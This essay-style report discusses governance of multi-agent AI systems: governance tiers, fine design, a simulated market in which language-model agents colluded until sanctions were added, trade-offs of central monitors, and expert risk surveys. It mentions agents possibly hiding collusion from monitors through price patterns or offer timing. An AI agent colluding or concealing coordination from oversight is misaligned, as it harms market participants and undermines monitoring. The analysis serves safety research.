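*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that the agents can be assumed to share. The tiers roughly match SEBoK's directed, collaborative and virtual systems.

| Tier | Example | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | A company's own claims-processing agents | The company, for every agent |
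| Federated governance | Several companies' agents in a marketplace with agreed rules | The members jointly, though each company still controls its own agents |
| Open environment | Agents dealing with unknown counterparties on the public internet | Nobody for the whole system, though various bodies can each set rules for a part |

Suppose a retailer's buying agent and a supplier's sales agent agree on an order, but the supplier delivers 10,000 units instead of 1,000. The retailer's log shows what its agent sent, the supplier's log shows how the sales agent interpreted it, and each log may look normal by itself. AWS owned all the records of its outage, whereas Hugging Face could see an intrusion on its servers but not the agents' reasoning, which was in OpenAI's records. Companies can agree beforehand to use common transaction numbers and give an investigator access to their logs, but those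 logs may contain prices and customer data they want to keep from one another.

The two companies also cannot judge a joint test by a single score, because the retailer wants a low price and the supplier a high one. They could still agree on narrower requirements, for example that a person must confirm any order above a certain size. Within one company, a manager can settle a conflict between two agents' instructions, but separate companies have to negotiate or rely on a contract.

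Updates can disrupt joint testing even when everyone cooperates. If 20 companies in a marketplace each update their agents once a quarter, an agent changes every four or five days on average. If the updates come at random times, a two-week joint test has less than a 5% chance of finishing before one of the agents changes. The companies could agree on fixed dates for updates, but an urgent security repair could not wait for the next date.

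In an open environment, a company can restrict its agent, for instance by letting it read public prices but not sign contracts, but it then loses much of the benefit of a general-purpose agent. Otherwise, the company must rely partly on rules and infrastructure that others maintain. Reid and colleagues try to identify who can act on each risk and which risks no existing body can address. They acknowledge that some of the controls depend on tools that are still underdeveloped, including methods for evaluating groups of agents and standards for identifying them.

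### Rules for the environment

*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the agents' surroundings so that following the rules becomes their best choice. It builds on *Distributional AGI Safety*, in which Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the possibility that general intelligence will first emerge from many specialised agents that trade and delegate work, rather than in a single model. Making each model safe would then not be enough, so they call for controls on how agents interact.

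Pierucci and colleagues set out such controls in a "governance graph". It defines who can act, what others can observe, which actions carry a cost, and how evidence is kept and reviewed. In a market of selling agents, this might work as follows:

1. Each company registers its agent under a lasting identity.
2. Public rules allow the agent to change its prices but forbid it to agree on them with rivals.
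3. A monitor compares the agent's behaviour with the rules while the market runs.
4. An agent that breaks a rule pays a fine or loses access for a time.
5. The market keeps a record of the evidence and the penalty, so that others can review the decision.

A simple calculation shows how large the fine must be. Let g be the gain from breaking a rule and F the fine. An agent that breaks the rule receives the fine with probability q, and one that follows it receives the fine by mistake with probability r. Following the rule pays at least as well if

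g ≤ (q − r)F

Suppose a seller gains £400 by cheating, the chance of fining a cheat is q = 0.2, and the chance of fining an honest seller by mistake is r = 0.05. The fine must then be at least £2,667 to deter cheating. At that level an honest seller loses £133 on average through mistaken fines, so a harsh penalty with poor detection can drive honest sellers away.

Breaking the rule becomes profitable again if a company can abandon its agent's identity and register a new one for £500, because the company then never loses more than £500. The market could require a deposit of £2,667 from every seller, but this would make it harder for small firms to enter.

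A companion paper by the same group tests the approach in a simulated Cournot market, in which sellers choose how much to supply and can raise the price by supplying less. The researchers ran 90 trials under each of three conditions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of trials without extra rules and in 5.6% with the governance graph and its sanctions. A ban on collusion written into the agents' instructions brought no reliable improvement.

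The large reduction is encouraging, but collusion is easier to recognise in an experiment because the experimenters know the market's demand and costs, which a real authority has to estimate. Agents facing sanctions may also learn to hide their cooperation. Pierucci and colleagues warn that agents could signal to one another through price patterns or the timing of offers.

Pierucci and colleagues intend these institutions to complement the training of individual models. Anthropic's staged dispute over a Python program supports doing both, because in the same setting, agents running on Mythos 5 made peace far more often than those running on two older models.

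### Five controls and their side effects

| Control | Failure it addresses | Cost | New failure it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocol | Miscoordination, as when two agents edit the same file | Slow negotiations and less freedom to improve the design | A defect in the protocol affects every participant |
| Rate limit | Flooded queues and runaway feedback | Delays when an agent has a good reason to act fast | Owners register many agents to get round the limit |
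| Required diversity of models | Correlated failure | Some owners must use a worse or more expensive model | Agents clash because they follow different conventions |
| Central monitor | Harmful patterns that no single owner can see | Staff, computing and loss of confidentiality | The monitor becomes a common point of failure |
| Liability | Harm to people outside the transaction | Insurance and legal disputes | Owners keep fewer records to avoid creating evidence |

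TCAS is a shared protocol that coordinates aircraft with different owners, but it also gave them all the same faulty reversal rule. A rate limit is easier to introduce, but it needs a reliable way to identify who owns each agent. If each agent may send one request a second, an owner with 30 registered agents can still send 30 a second. Stricter limits can also change behaviour before they take effect, as may have happened in China in 2016 when a trading halt was approaching.

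Using different models helps only in some systems. Suppose an unusual document has a 1% chance of making any given model fail. If four agents use the same model and fail together, the chance that all four fail is also 1%. If they use four models that fail independently, the chance falls to one in 100 million. This is a great improvement if the job needs only one of the agents to succeed.

But if the job needs all four agents, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, compared with 1% when they share a model, so diversity makes failure almost four times as likely. A regulator would need to know how the agents depend on one another before requiring diversity. Models from different companies may also share training data and therefore some weaknesses, so the real benefit of diversity would be smaller than these figures suggest.

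The main difficulty for a central monitor may be the number of false alarms. Suppose agents interact a million times a day and 100 of those interactions are harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 10,100 alarms, of which only 99 are genuine. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the operator needs about 105 people working eight-hour days. One of the failures Reid and colleagues examine is oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

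The operator must also decide what happens when the monitor fails. If all agents have to stop, a monitor that works 99.9% of the time halts every owner's agents for nearly nine hours a year. If they may continue, they run unmonitored during those hours, and an attacker has a reason to disable the monitor. A monitor with access to every seller's plans could also help the sellers collude, so neither a seller nor the sellers' common software supplier should own it.

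Liability, like the toll in Braess's network, can make owners pay for harm they cause to others. Designing it is harder when many owners contribute to one failure. Suppose ten firms' agents together cause a loss of £100 million, which any one of the firms could have prevented by spending £15 million. If a court divides the loss equally, each firm expects to pay £10 million and has no reason to spend £15 million. Charging the whole loss to the firm that could have prevented it most cheaply would restore the incentive. But the court would have to identify that firm, probably from logs that the firms control.

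### How serious the problem is

Evidence from deployed systems is limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment backed by more than 30 countries. Reid and colleagues write that the report also finds that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent fails, and that interactions between agents add further risks. The report appeared before the Hugging Face intrusion, which caused real damage but began in a test without the usual safeguards. Most of the other evidence on language-model agents comes from simulations and staged encounters, which can show how a failure works but not how common it is.

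Experts' estimates are another, weaker guide. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds and may revise their own. The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years. One was "multi-agent risks", which included conflict, collusion, cascading failures and new security weaknesses. For this risk, 109 experts said they had relevant expertise.

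Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe, which included dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and false information. The experts also estimated each risk's chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to society. The average estimate was at least 5% for every risk and above 10% for only five. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their average lies between 5% and 10%.

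That probability would be alarming for any engineered system, but it should carry limited weight. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, and they may be unusually worried about those. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The experts may also have imagined different precautions, because the survey described them only briefly. On the other hand, they finished their ratings before the incidents of 2026.

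In their comments, the experts disagreed about what kind of risk this is. One feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that it could not switch them off to find a fault. Another saw interactions mainly as a catalyst for other risks and thought transparency and controls on deployed systems could reduce them. If interactions do act mainly through other risks, ranking them separately understates their importance, because some of the harm will appear under other headings, such as cyberattacks.

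For most of the 24 risks, the experts assigned the greatest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, none may act on it. They also think the experts' disagreements about responsibility are largely about values. For example, more data would not settle whether companies that supply computing infrastructure should answer for multi-agent risks, because that depends on how one judges distant causes.

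In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists scored research areas in AI reliability and security by multiplying each area's importance by its tractability. Research on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly, which suggests that specialists consider the problem important and open to progress. The scores don't measure how likely serious harm is.

Scenarios can suggest failures to test for before anyone has observed them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* describes a hypothetical scenario involving a smart electricity grid. An example with invented numbers shows how agents could strain a grid. Suppose 100,000 households have agents that charge their electric cars at the lowest price. Electricity is cheap for six hours from midnight, and each car draws 7 kilowatts for two hours. If every agent starts at midnight, demand jumps by 700 megawatts, roughly the output of a large generating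 unit.

Each agent has chosen well for its household, and testing one car would reveal nothing wrong. If the agents instead pick random starting times between midnight and 4 a.m., the peak falls to about 350 megawatts and builds over two hours. Every car still finishes charging before the price rises. Households lose nothing by following this rule as long as their cars are ready by morning, so the grid operator would need neither fines nor control over each car.
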